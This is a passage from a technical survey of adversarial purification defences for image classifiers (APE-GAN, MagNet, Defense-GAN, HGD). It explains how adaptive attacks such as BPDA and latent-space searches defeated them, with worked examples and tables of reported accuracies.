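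An attacker who applies the chain rule through both the purifier and the classifier can find a perturbation that survives purification. Averaging spreads each pair's weights evenly, so the combined network has weights −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the worst perturbation is now (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). Both pixels in a pair change by the same amount, so averaging leaves the perturbation unchanged, and the score falls by 0.2. The purifier has helped a little, since the attacker would now need 0.25 per pixel to lower the score by 0.5, but measuring how much it helped requires the adaptive attack.

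### How much APE-GAN added

Carlini and Wagner tested the released APE-GAN code on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, targeting a random wrong class for each image. The attack succeeded every time, with or without the purifier, so the purifier's effect is better judged by the mean L2 size of the perturbation the attack needed.

| Dataset | Classifier alone | With APE-GAN | Increase |
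|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |

These perturbations are much smaller than the ones APE-GAN learned to remove. Its FGSM training examples could have an L2 norm of 8.4 on MNIST, almost four times the 2.17 that defeated it. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 can reach 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, more than seven times 0.72. (Both comparisons assume that pixel values span a range of 1 in the two papers.)

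Carlini and Wagner conclude that all three defences they studied increase robustness by about the same amount, roughly 30%. That is a fair overall average, but it describes APE-GAN poorly, because APE-GAN has both the smallest and the largest of the six increases (three defences on two datasets). By the same calculation, MagNet raised the required perturbation by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. The third defence, which combines noisy training images with a bounded activation function, raised it by 26% and 20%.

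Even the 67% is less impressive than it looks, because the paper uses a separate undefended CIFAR-10 baseline for each defence, and these range from 0.30 to 0.56. Differences between the undefended classifiers therefore seem to matter more than adding APE-GAN.

### Why the purified images were worse

Carlini and Wagner also found that the generator made the perturbation about a third larger. The mean distance from the original images was 4.3 for the adversarial examples and 5.8 for the purified versions. In their pictures, faint lines in the adversarial examples become more pronounced after purification.

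An attack on the combined network favours perturbations that have a large effect after purification, so it will find any that the generator enlarges. A generator trained on MNIST could learn to enlarge some of them. Most pixels in the training data are close to black or white, and FGSM moved them by at most 0.3, so a generator could do well by pushing dark pixels towards black and light ones towards white. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.6, such a generator will output something near 1. Carlini and Wagner didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the faint lines.

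The two distances need some caution because the paper doesn't give their norm or dataset, and 4.3 matches neither of the mean L2 distances in its results. The paper also doesn't report how far the generator moves a clean image, so part of the 5.8 may be ordinary reconstruction error. But Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*. They ran an adaptive PGD attack on a purifier they don't name, and the mean L1 distance from the original rose from 7.51 before purification to 18.68 after it.

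### MagNet and its secret weights

Meng and Chen (2017) had already accepted in *MagNet* that a purifier and a classifier form one network. In their defence, detectors reject an image if, for example, an auto-encoder rebuilds it poorly, and a reformer, another auto-encoder, purifies the rest. None of these networks trains on adversarial examples. On MNIST, MagNet either rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of the examples from nine of the ten oblivious attacks tested.

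Meng and Chen point out that an attacker who knows MagNet's weights can treat MagNet and the classifier as a single classifier. When they ran the CW attack on the reformer and classifier together, accuracy fell to practically zero. Their solution was to keep the weights secret. In their "grey-box" setting, the attacker knows the defence's architecture, training data and training procedure, but not its weights.

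To make the weights hard to guess, they trained eight auto-encoders with a loss term that favors differences between them, then picked one at random at test time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 90% and 94% when examples computed on one auto-encoder were purified by a different one. When the auto-encoder was picked at random, accuracy was about 81%.

The 81% results mostly from the attacker's one-in-eight chance of guessing the right auto-encoder, since ⅞ of 92.5% is 81%. If the system picks an auto-encoder at random each time it receives an image, the attacker can keep sending the same image. The chance of meeting the right auto-encoder at least once in eight attempts is 1 − (⅞)⁸, or about 66%.

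The test was also an easy one because the CW examples used the fragile setting κ = 0 and had to fool only one auto-encoder. Carlini and Wagner corrected both weaknesses. They trained 32 auto-encoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and looked for a single image that fooled all of them:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ max( max{Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −1 ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

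Here Rⱼ is the j-th local reformer, Dⱼ is the score of the j-th local detector and τⱼ is the score above which that detector rejects an image. The −1 sets κ to 1, so the target class must score slightly higher than every other class. The last sum penalises any image that a detector would reject. For extra safety, Carlini and Wagner made their local detectors stricter than the defender's, with thresholds that rejected 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%.

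Examples computed this way got past the real MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The mean L2 perturbation was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for the undefended classifiers. Carlini and Wagner hadn't tuned the settings, so a more careful attacker could probably succeed with smaller perturbations.

An attacker using EAD, the L1-based attack that gets past MagNet without being tailored to it, may not need local copies. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* reported in 2018 that, at the best settings, about 90% of EAD examples passed MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the CW attack. The EAD perturbations were larger, with a mean L2 norm of 2.80 on MNIST against 1.48 for CW, which may explain some of their advantage.

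The researchers had to train MagNet themselves and couldn't reproduce its original scores, so the original might have done better. When they tried to strengthen their version, wider auto-encoders and two more detectors cut EAD's best success rate to 66% on MNIST, but wider auto-encoders raised it to 94% on CIFAR-10.

### What secrecy is worth

Meng and Chen borrowed the idea of secret weights from cryptography, where an attacker may know everything about a cipher except its key. The analogy is weak. A key that is wrong by one bit normally decrypts a message into nonsense, so a nearly correct key doesn't help the attacker. But auto-encoders that learn the same task from the same data behave alike, and an image that fools 32 of them will probably fool the 33rd. The attacker can therefore train similar auto-encoders instead of finding the secret weights. This takes little compute because MagNet's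 auto-encoders are small.

Later experiments roughly measure how much each kind of secrecy helps APE-GAN withstand attacks. In *CAP-GAN*, Kang, Tran and colleagues (2021) rebuilt APE-GAN for CIFAR-10 and attacked it with an L∞ budget of 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. Without an attack, the classifier was 92.8% accurate alone and 84.2% with APE-GAN in front. The last column below shows the accuracy with APE-GAN under each attack.

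| What the attacker uses | Attack | Adaptive? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surrogate classifier | PGD, 40 steps | No | 72.3 |
| The real classifier's weights | PGD, 40 steps | No | 55.3 |
| The whole system's output scores | Square, 5 restarts | Yes | 24.0 |
| The classifier's weights and the purifier's outputs | PGD, 40 steps, approximate gradient | Yes | 0.09 |
| All weights | PGD, 40 steps | Yes | 0.02 |

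The undefended classifier scored 0.01% under PGD with 40 steps. APE-GAN raised accuracy against an attacker with full access by only 0.01 percentage points, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by nearly nine points. A classifier with adversarial training and no purifier scored 45.2% under attack.

Two of the adaptive attacks don't need the purifier's weights. Square is a random search that uses only the system's output scores. The other attack approximates the gradient by running images through the purifier as usual but replacing J with the identity matrix, as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. This approximation is often reasonable because a purifier is supposed to change clean images very little.

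The shortcut can also fail. In the four-pixel example, it would produce exactly the perturbation that averaging removes. Kang and colleagues found this failure in another purifier, HGD, which kept 71.8% accuracy under the shortcut but only 0.01% under the exact gradient. Hiding the weights can therefore defeat a particular attack, but the Square attack reduced HGD's accuracy to 14.3% without using the weights.

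Secrecy helps most when the attacker can neither query the system nor guess what kind of defence it uses. If the attacker can see output scores, APE-GAN keeps at most 24% accuracy even with its weights hidden. If the attacker can't query the system but the type of defence is public, they can train local copies. Kang and colleagues didn't try this against APE-GAN, though its short training and public code would make it easy. Other researchers soon stopped treating MagNet as a serious baseline, and *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) left it out of its comparisons partly because MagNet offered no white-box security.

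### Testing the purifier and classifier together

The later results don't contradict the error rates that Shen and colleagues measured with oblivious attacks. But once the defence is public, a defender has little reason to expect attackers to ignore the purifier.

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a defence first try adaptive white-box attacks on it. If the claim is only that the defence works while its weights are secret, the test examples should come from attacking a copy of the defence, not an unprotected classifier. Kang and colleagues report that, under PGD with 40 steps, the same purifier on the same dataset scores 55.3% when the attack leaves it out and 0.02% when the attack includes it.

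Joint testing can also reveal that a purifier does harm. An attack on an ordinary classifier can hardly show this, because accuracy under attack is already near zero without the purifier. Zhou and colleagues therefore put APE-GAN in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained the purifier on PGD examples instead of FGSM examples and gave the attacker full access to both networks. The figures are accuracy in per cent under 40-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, for three adversarial training methods.

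| Adversarial training method | Classifier alone | With APE-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (PGD examples) | 43.3 | 27.4 |
| MMA | 43.6 | 29.0 |
| MART | 48.5 | 34.3 |

Adding APE-GAN lowered each classifier's accuracy under attack by 14 to 16 points. The classifiers had learned to withstand small changes to their input, but the purifier had not, and it could turn a small change into a larger one before passing it on. Shen and colleagues had reported that APE-GAN and adversarial training worked well together against sparse attacks on MNIST, but those attacks were oblivious. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since adding APE-GAN changed it by less than half a point in all three cases.

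Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the loss of robustness to APE-GAN's training examples, which came from attacks on the classifier alone. Retraining APE-GAN on examples computed against the purifier and classifier together improved its robustness, but didn't fully recover what was lost by adding the purifier. They then designed their own purifier for adaptive attacks. Placed in front of the standard adversarially trained classifier, it scored 41.7% under PGD, still slightly below the classifier's 43.3% without any purifier.

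## Defense-GAN: classifying the nearest image the generator can produce

Carlini and Wagner could attack APE-GAN and MagNet easily because both purifiers are ordinary networks whose gradients an attacker can compute. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed a purifier whose gradients are harder to compute. It searches the images a trained generator can produce for one close to the input, then passes that image to the classifier. Under the CW attack, one of their MNIST classifiers labelled 14.1% of test images correctly without Defense-GAN and 98.9% with it. Other researchers later cut Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 55%, and then to 3%.

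### Searching the generator's range

Samangouei and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), in which the discriminator gives each image a score instead of a probability:

min over G, max over D: E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

The discriminator learns to score real images above generated ones, and the generator learns to reduce the difference between the scores. Defense-GAN uses this version because it trains more stably than the original GAN. Training uses only clean images and does not involve a classifier.

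After training, the generator's weights stay fixed. To purify an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the vector z* that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖²

Defense-GAN starts from a random z, computes how the squared distance responds to each number in z, and moves z a small step in the direction that reduces the distance. It takes L such steps from each of R random starts and keeps the z with the smallest distance, z*. The classifier then receives G(z*) instead of x.

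Suppose a generator for the four-pixel images turns two numbers, z₁ and z₂, into the image (z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂). Its range, the set of all images it can output, contains every image in which the first two pixels match and the last two match. The nearest such image to any input replaces each pair of pixels with its mean, so the search has the same effect as the averaging purifier in the discussion of APE-GAN. It removes the FGSM perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) completely, because this generator can't produce it.

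Defense-GAN can therefore be trained without adversarial examples. APE-GAN learns to recognize and undo FGSM perturbations, whereas Defense-GAN relies on the generator being unable to reproduce a perturbation, whichever attack made it. Carlini and Wagner described APE-GAN as also projecting adversarial examples onto the region of realistic images, but its architecture doesn't enforce this, because its single forward pass can output almost any image, while Defense-GAN is restricted to images in the generator's range.

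The restriction is also a risk, since the generator has to reproduce every clean image well enough for the classifier. Samangouei and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero during training, provided the networks have enough capacity and training converges. Real GANs may not meet these conditions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested Defense-GAN only on MNIST because its researchers found that it was not accurate on CIFAR-10. (Later purifiers use diffusion models, which handle such photographs better.)

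### Accuracy in the original tests

The main tests used four classifier architectures on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, with L = 200 and R = 10. The classifiers used with Defense-GAN were trained on the generator's reconstructions of the training images, although training on the originals gave similar results in most of the black-box tests. The figures are accuracy in per cent, first for the classifier alone and then with Defense-GAN. FGSM used ε = 0.3.

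| Classifier | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, CW | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7 | 21.7 → 98.8 | 14.1 → 98.9 | 93.4 | 10.2 → 87.9 |
| B | 96.2 | 2.2 → 95.6 | 3.2 → 91.6 | 74.7 | 10.2 → 62.9 |
| C | 99.6 | 33.1 → 98.9 | 12.6 → 98.9 | 93.3 | 13.9 → 89.6 |
| D | 99.2 | 3.8 → 98.0 | 3.2 → 98.3 | 89.2 | 8.2 → 87.5 |

On MNIST, Defense-GAN almost restored the clean accuracy. Adversarial training on FGSM examples did much worse, with classifier A reaching 65.1% under FGSM and 7.7% under CW. Defense-GAN gave weaker results when the task was to classify gender in 64 × 64 photographs of faces. With only two random starts per image, classifier A's accuracy fell from 96.5% without an attack to 92.6% under FGSM and 82.1% under CW.

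Samangouei and colleagues meant these attacks to be adaptive. Their attacker knew every weight of the classifier and the generator, and the random starting points of the search.

### Steps, restarts and running time

The number of steps affects clean and adversarial images differently. Samangouei and colleagues measured this on MNIST with a fifth classifier, F. The attacker had no access to F's weights and computed FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 on a surrogate. The figures are accuracies in per cent with R = 10.

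| Steps L | No attack | Black-box FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7 | 79.6 |
| 50 | 95.7 | 85.2 |
| 100 | 97.3 | 89.5 |
| 200 | 98.6 | 92.1 |
| 400 | 98.7 | 93.3 |
| 800 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| 1,600 | 99.6 | 90.8 |

Accuracy on clean images keeps rising with more search steps because the search reproduces the input more closely. Under attack, accuracy peaks at around 400 to 800 steps and then falls. Samangouei and colleagues explain that after too many steps the search starts to reproduce some of the perturbation too. The real generator, unlike the four-pixel one, can evidently produce part of an FGSM perturbation, so part of the protection comes from stopping early.

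Restarts matter even more. With L = 100, a single start gave 70.4% accuracy on clean images and 53.3% under attack, while twenty starts gave 99.7% and 94.6%. The search problem has many local minima, and a single descent often ends in a poor one. Some images must also be harder to find than others. If each start failed independently on 30% of clean images, five starts would all fail on about 0.2% of them, but the error rate with five starts was 4.8%.

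On one graphics card, Defense-GAN's search took about 0.68 seconds per image at L = 200 and R = 10, or nearly two hours for the 10,000 MNIST test images. The time grows in proportion to L. Extra starts add less time because they can run in parallel, and increasing the number of starts from one to twenty raised the time from 0.54 to 0.83 seconds.

### Stronger perturbations and detection

Larger perturbations hurt Defense-GAN much more on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. With L = 400, classifier F's accuracy under black-box FGSM on MNIST fell from 98.6% at ε = 0.1 to 93.1% at ε = 0.3. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from 88.4% at ε = 0.1 to 74.9% at ε = 0.2 and 51.3% at ε = 0.3. Samangouei and colleagues point out that at ε = 0.3 the clothing pictures are hard even for people to recognise.

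They also suggest detecting attacks by reconstruction error, as MagNet does. Clean images should lie closer to the generator's range than adversarial ones, so a system could reject any input with

‖G(z*) − x‖² > θ

where θ is a threshold that the defender chooses. In their tests, detection worked well when L and R were large, and the number of restarts again made a big difference. At very small ε, it became difficult to catch attacks without rejecting many clean images. The test also assumes that adversarial examples lie outside the range, and an attacker can choose examples that don't.

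### Obfuscated gradients

Samangouei and colleagues expected gradient attacks to have difficulty with the search. One step of it is

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η ∇𝓏 ‖G(zₖ) − x‖²

where η is the step size. An attacker who wants to know how x affects z* has to apply the chain rule through all L steps, which means treating the search as one very deep network. The influence of an early step on the final answer is a product of up to 200 factors. If each factor were 0.9, the product would be less than a billionth, and if each were 1.1, it would be about 190 million. Neither gives the attacker a usable gradient.

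An attack that relies on a useless gradient fails even if adversarial examples exist. The original results contain a sign that this happened. The table below shows the accuracy of classifier A, in per cent, under FGSM with ε = 0.3. The black-box attacker used a surrogate with architecture B or E.

| FGSM computed on | MNIST, alone | MNIST, with Defense-GAN | Fashion-MNIST, alone | Fashion-MNIST, with Defense-GAN |
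|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 21.7 | 98.8 | 10.2 | 87.9 |
| Surrogate B | 63.4 | 93.1 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| Surrogate E | 54.3 | 91.4 | 36.5 | 47.9 |

The white-box attack did the most damage without Defense-GAN, as expected, but the black-box attacks did more damage than the white-box attack when the defense was used. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker with full access who followed the black-box procedure would have cut the accuracy from 87.9% to 47.9%. Perturbation size can't explain this difference, since ε was 0.3 in every row.

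The CW attack has no fixed budget, so it should always succeed eventually. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* took the attack's low success rate against Defense-GAN as evidence that differentiating through the search breaks the gradients. The attack may also have been badly tuned, since even the undefended classifier A kept 14.1% accuracy against it. Samangouei and colleagues ran it for 100 iterations with c fixed at 100 instead of searching for a good value of c.

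The 2018 paper defines obfuscated gradients as gradients that a defence's own design makes useless to an attacker. Its researchers found them in seven of the nine defences they examined, in three forms:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or point the wrong way, for example because the defence rounds pixel values.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
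- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as Defense-GAN's search.

For shattered gradients, the paper introduces backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence as usual in the forward pass, but replaces the troublesome part with a similar differentiable function when computing the gradient. For a purifier P, the simplest replacement is the identity function, the shortcut that Kang and colleagues used against APE-GAN:

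∇ₓ C(P(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ C(u), evaluated at u = P(x)

The forward pass has to use the real purifier, because using the replacement in both directions makes the attack much weaker or completely ineffective.

BPDA doesn't differentiate through the search for the nearest image, so it also works on Defense-GAN, but only partly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that it cut accuracy on MNIST to 55%. By contrast, BPDA cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a purifier with a different generative model, from a claimed 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10.

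The four-pixel example suggests one reason for the partial success. The classifier's weights are 1, −2, 1.5 and −0.5, so an attack that follows the approximate gradient changes the pixels in proportion to (−1, 2, −1.5, 0.5). After the search, only (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) remains. This remainder still lowers the score, but its L2 length is 1, compared with 2.7 for the original change, so the attacker uses most of the allowed perturbation on changes that the purifier removes.

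### Adversarial images inside the range

An attacker can avoid this waste by searching only among images the generator can produce. In the four-pixel example, these include the perturbation (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which averaging leaves unchanged. For the real generator, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* solves

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ rewards misclassification. This is the CW attack with z as the variable instead of the pixels. The search has disappeared from the problem, because a perfect search would return G(z) unchanged. The attacker only needs the gradient through the generator and the classifier, which together form an ordinary network.

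The attack starts from the z that best reproduces the original image and takes 50,000 steps, which takes under a minute per image. It found a misclassified image in the generator's range every time. On average, these images were 1.46 times as far from the originals as the adversarial examples for an undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would therefore offer little protection, and its detector would miss these images because the defense would reconstruct them with zero error.

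The actual Defense-GAN resisted adversarial images made by the generator because its gradient descent is inexact. Given such an image G(z), it doesn't recover the same z, and the slightly different image it returns often gets the correct label. The defence's main idea had failed, but this inexactness still gave some protection. In his slides for a conference talk, Carlini (2018) listed Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge for other researchers because "[w]e were able to break it only partially".

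### How large the budget was

The 55% figure is for a maximum distortion of 0.0051, which looks tiny. The main text of *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes this as a root-mean-square distortion normalised by the number of pixels, which is easy to misread. If 0.0051 were an ordinary root-mean-square change per pixel, the perturbation's L2 length would be 0.0051 × √784, or about 0.14.

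The paper's supplement shows that distortion is the L2 length divided by 784. It gives the mean distortion for the undefended classifier as 0.0019 per pixel, or 1.45 un-normalised, and 1.45/784 ≈ 0.0019. A distortion of 0.0051 therefore means an L2 length of 0.0051 × 784 ≈ 4.0.

That limit is large for MNIST. An attacker could turn 16 pixels from fully black to fully white, or change every pixel by 0.14, without exceeding it. It is almost three times the average change that fooled the undefended classifier. But FGSM with ε = 0.3 can reach a length of 8.4, so Samangouei and colleagues had claimed high accuracy against perturbations twice as long as this limit.

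### The latent-pair attack

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, took up the challenge. They began with an idealised defence they call invert-and-classify. It searches for the nearest G(z), rejects the input if the distance is η or more, and otherwise classifies G(z). Suppose an attacker changes a real image x into x′, with an L2 distance of at most ε between them, and that the defence accepts both. If it reconstructs them as G(z) and G(z′), the triangle inequality gives

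‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + η = 2η + ε

With η = 1 and ε = 1.5, for example, the two reconstructions can be at most 3.5 apart. Every successful attack on the defence therefore implies a pair of generated images within 2η + ε of each other that the classifier treats differently. Jalal and colleagues look for such pairs directly:

maximise over z and z′: loss( C(G(z)), C(G(z′)) ), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

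They call this the overpowered attack because the attacker chooses both images and decides where the defence's search ends. The largest achievable loss is an upper bound on the loss any real attack could cause. If it is small, the defence is safe even when its search works badly. But failing to find a harmful pair doesn't prove that none exists, because gradient methods may miss the maximum.

The converse doesn't hold, because a harmful pair may be far from any real image and so may be weak evidence about the defence. The generator's output changes continuously with z, so if the classifier assigns two different labels within the generator's range, there must be a boundary between them with almost identical images on either side. Any such classifier would fail a test that only counted changed labels. The size of the loss is more informative, because a sensible classifier should have low confidence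 near the boundary.

In an experiment on photographs of faces, 57% of the pairs that met the distance limit received different gender labels. The images often mixed features of both classes, and the two in a pair differed by small changes to facial hair or the eyes. None of these images changed the label after the full defence had processed them, again because the search was imperfect.

### Breaking the imperfect search

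To attack Defense-GAN itself, Jalal and colleagues fixed one side of the pair to a real test image x with label y. They also allowed for the search returning a slightly different image from the one they gave it:

maximise over z: average over τ of ℓ( C(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖), y ), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖/784 ≤ 0.0051

Here ℓ is the CW loss, the amount by which the highest wrong logit exceeds the correct one, and τ is random noise, which the formula scales to an L2 length of σ. At each step, the attack averages the loss over 100 noise samples, which is called expectation over transformation. An image with a high average loss is likely to keep its wrong label when the search moves it a little. The confidence parameter κ in the CW attack has a similar purpose.

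The formula contains no gradient through the search. The search's 200 steps, which were meant to stop a white-box attacker, affect only how much noise the attacker should allow for.

With σ = 0.5, Defense-GAN's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images fell to 3%. This test used the settings from the 2018 attack, with 20,000 search steps and 20 restarts, instead of the 200 steps and 10 restarts that Samangouei and colleagues had used. These settings could have favoured the attacker, since longer searches reproduce more of the perturbation. They would also make the defence impractical, because it would take about a hundred times as long to run as the original.

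Jalal and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with the original settings, whose shorter search returns noticeably different images from one run to the next. They tried six values of σ between 1 and 3.5 for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%. Trying several values gives the attacker several chances against a defence that makes random choices, so a single attempt would probably succeed less often, but an attacker who can query the system could also make several attempts.

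Jalal and colleagues used 0.0051, a figure from the BPDA attack, as a hard limit on distortion. They say it was the average distortion in that attack, while the earlier paper reports it as the maximum, so their budget was either the same or slightly stricter. The drop from 55% to 3% therefore came from a better attack, not from larger perturbations.

### Realistic images that classifiers get wrong

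Jalal and colleagues counted the original image's label as the correct one. With a perturbation of length 4, it would be reassuring to have people check that the digit is still the same. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, had people check the labels of generated images that don't start from a test image. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people and the classifier label differently. Such an image has no original and no limit on perturbation size, so it falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial example as a slightly changed input.

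Their generator takes a class label as well as a random vector, so the attacker can ask for a picture of a 3 and search for one that the target model calls a 5. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- The target model's loss for the wrong label, which falls as the model becomes more confident that the 3 is a 5.
- A penalty for moving z far from its random starting point, without which the search might keep finding the same image.
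- The loss of a separate classifier, trained along with the GAN, for the intended label. This is meant to keep the image looking like a 3.

The separate classifier could also be wrong, so people made the final decision. Five crowd workers labelled each image, with the option of marking it as not a valid digit. The researchers took the majority vote, which had matched the true label for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST images in a trial.

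Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which mathematically guarantee a degree of robustness to small perturbations. For the stronger classifier, perturbations within an L∞ budget of 0.1 were guaranteed to cause errors on at most 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 misclassified images of each digit against it, and people recognised the intended digit in 88.8% of them. The figure for the other classifier was 86.6%. The guarantee covers only small changes to existing images, so these results don't contradict it.

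Unlike the success rates of ordinary attacks, these rates measure how often the generator produced the intended kind of image, because the target model mislabels every image in the count. The rate was lowest for images of the digit 1, at 57.3% for the stronger classifier. Against adversarially trained classifiers, it was 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN and 91.1% on photographs of faces.

When workers saw a generated image next to a real one, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out PGD examples 92.9% of the time. Those examples needed an L∞ budget of 0.31 to fool the same classifier about as often as the generated images did.

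These experiments didn't target Defense-GAN, whose generator has a different range, but they contradict the assumption behind it by showing that a classifier can misclassify an image that lies in a generator's range and is legible to people. Purification onto the range removes whatever the generator can't produce, but it can't correct the classifier's mistakes on images within the range.

Those mistakes depend heavily on the classifier. Song and colleagues took valid images that all fooled one adversarially trained MNIST network and tested them on other networks. An ordinary ResNet labelled 92.7% of them correctly, and the two certified classifiers 77.1% and 84.3%. Adding trainable noise of up to 0.3 per pixel made the images transfer better, cutting the ResNet's accuracy to 73.8%.

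A classifier can also learn to avoid such mistakes. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that ordinary adversarial training quickly stops the attack of Song and colleagues, because the generator stays fixed while the classifier learns to label its images correctly. The paper's own attack trains its generator against the classifier, and adversarial training failed to stop it. Jalal and colleagues also trained the classifier on latent pairs from their attack.

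## Purifiers trained on features and purifiers built on diffusion models

APE-GAN and Defense-GAN both use pixel differences to measure how good a purified image is. Some pixel changes affect a classifier more than others, so an image can be very close to the original and still get the wrong label. In late 2017 researchers began training purifiers on the classifier's internal response instead, and in 2022 others replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. Both kinds did well in their first tests but much worse once attackers computed accurate gradients through the purifier.

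### Small pixel errors that grow

In the four-pixel example, turning the FGSM perturbation into a uniform darkening defeated the attack without making the perturbation smaller. A purifier that instead halved every pixel change would cut the squared error to a quarter, but the score would still fall by 0.25. Halving therefore gives a lower pixel loss, even though the darkening protects the classifier better.

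In a deep network, each layer can enlarge the error it receives from the layer before. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured this effect on ImageNet with two purifiers trained to minimize pixel error. One was an auto-encoder, and the other was a U-net that predicts the perturbation and subtracts it from the input. The U-net has extra connections that carry fine detail past the network's narrow middle. The table gives the mean pixel distance from the clean image and the classifier's accuracy in per cent. The perturbation budgets are on a scale of 0 to 255.

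| Purifier | Pixel error, ε = 4 | Accuracy, ε = 4 | Pixel error, ε = 16 | Accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 14.5 | 0.044 | 14.4 |
| Auto-encoder | 0.036 | 51.4 | 0.036 | 36.7 |
| U-net | 0.014 | 20.0 | 0.016 | 13.8 |

At ε = 16 the U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, and accuracy fell slightly. At ε = 4 the auto-encoder doubled the pixel error and more than tripled the accuracy. (It also blurred clean images enough to cut clean accuracy from 76.7% to 58.3%, so it wasn't a good purifier either.)

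Liao and colleagues then compared the clean images with the U-net's purified versions at every layer of the classifier. The difference was small at first but grew from layer to layer. By the top layer, it was almost as large as for an unpurified adversarial example and much larger than for an image with random noise.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

Their solution, the High-level representation Guided Denoiser (HGD), keeps the U-net and changes its loss to

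loss = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

Here x̂ is the purified image, x is the clean original, and f is the output of a late layer of the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. One version compares the features in the last convolutional layer and another compares the logits, so neither needs labels. A third uses the ordinary classification loss, which requires labels.

The training set contained 210,000 adversarial images made from 30,000 ImageNet photographs. Liao and colleagues computed them with FGSM and its iterative form on three networks, separately and together, with perturbation budgets (ε) from 1 to 16. The next table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 16. The "familiar" attacks used networks that had also been used to make training images, and the "unfamiliar" attacks used a network that had not.

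| Defence | No attack | Familiar networks | Unfamiliar network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| U-net with pixel loss | 75.3 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| HGD, features | 76.1 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| HGD, logits | 76.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| HGD, labels | 74.9 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

The same purifier also worked for other classifiers. A version trained with Inception v3 raised a ResNet's accuracy under the familiar attacks from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% of a version trained with the ResNet itself. The purifier also worked on 250 classes that Liao and colleagues had left out of training. But every test used FGSM or its iterative form, so these results provide little evidence about other kinds of attack.

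HGD's purified images differed more from the originals, measured in pixels, than the adversarial examples did. Liao and colleagues conclude that HGD removes part of the adversarial perturbation and also adds a helpful one. An HGD-based entry won the defence track of a 2017 NIPS competition against 106 other teams.

All of these attacks were oblivious, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. HGD is differentiable and deterministic, so an attacker can run unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 4/255, a quarter of the larger budget in the original tests. Accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks produced the attacker's chosen label every time.

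The feature loss made the classifier respond to denoised images as it did to clean ones, but only on the training examples, which all came from attacks on classifiers without a denoiser. It gave no protection against perturbations chosen to survive the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini add that security against oblivious attacks, which don't take the defense into account, isn't useful in practice.

### A purifier trained without labels

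Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, wanted a purifier that would withstand unfamiliar attacks and work for tasks other than classification. They changed how the training perturbations are made. Their attack ignores labels and pushes the image's features as far as possible from where they started:

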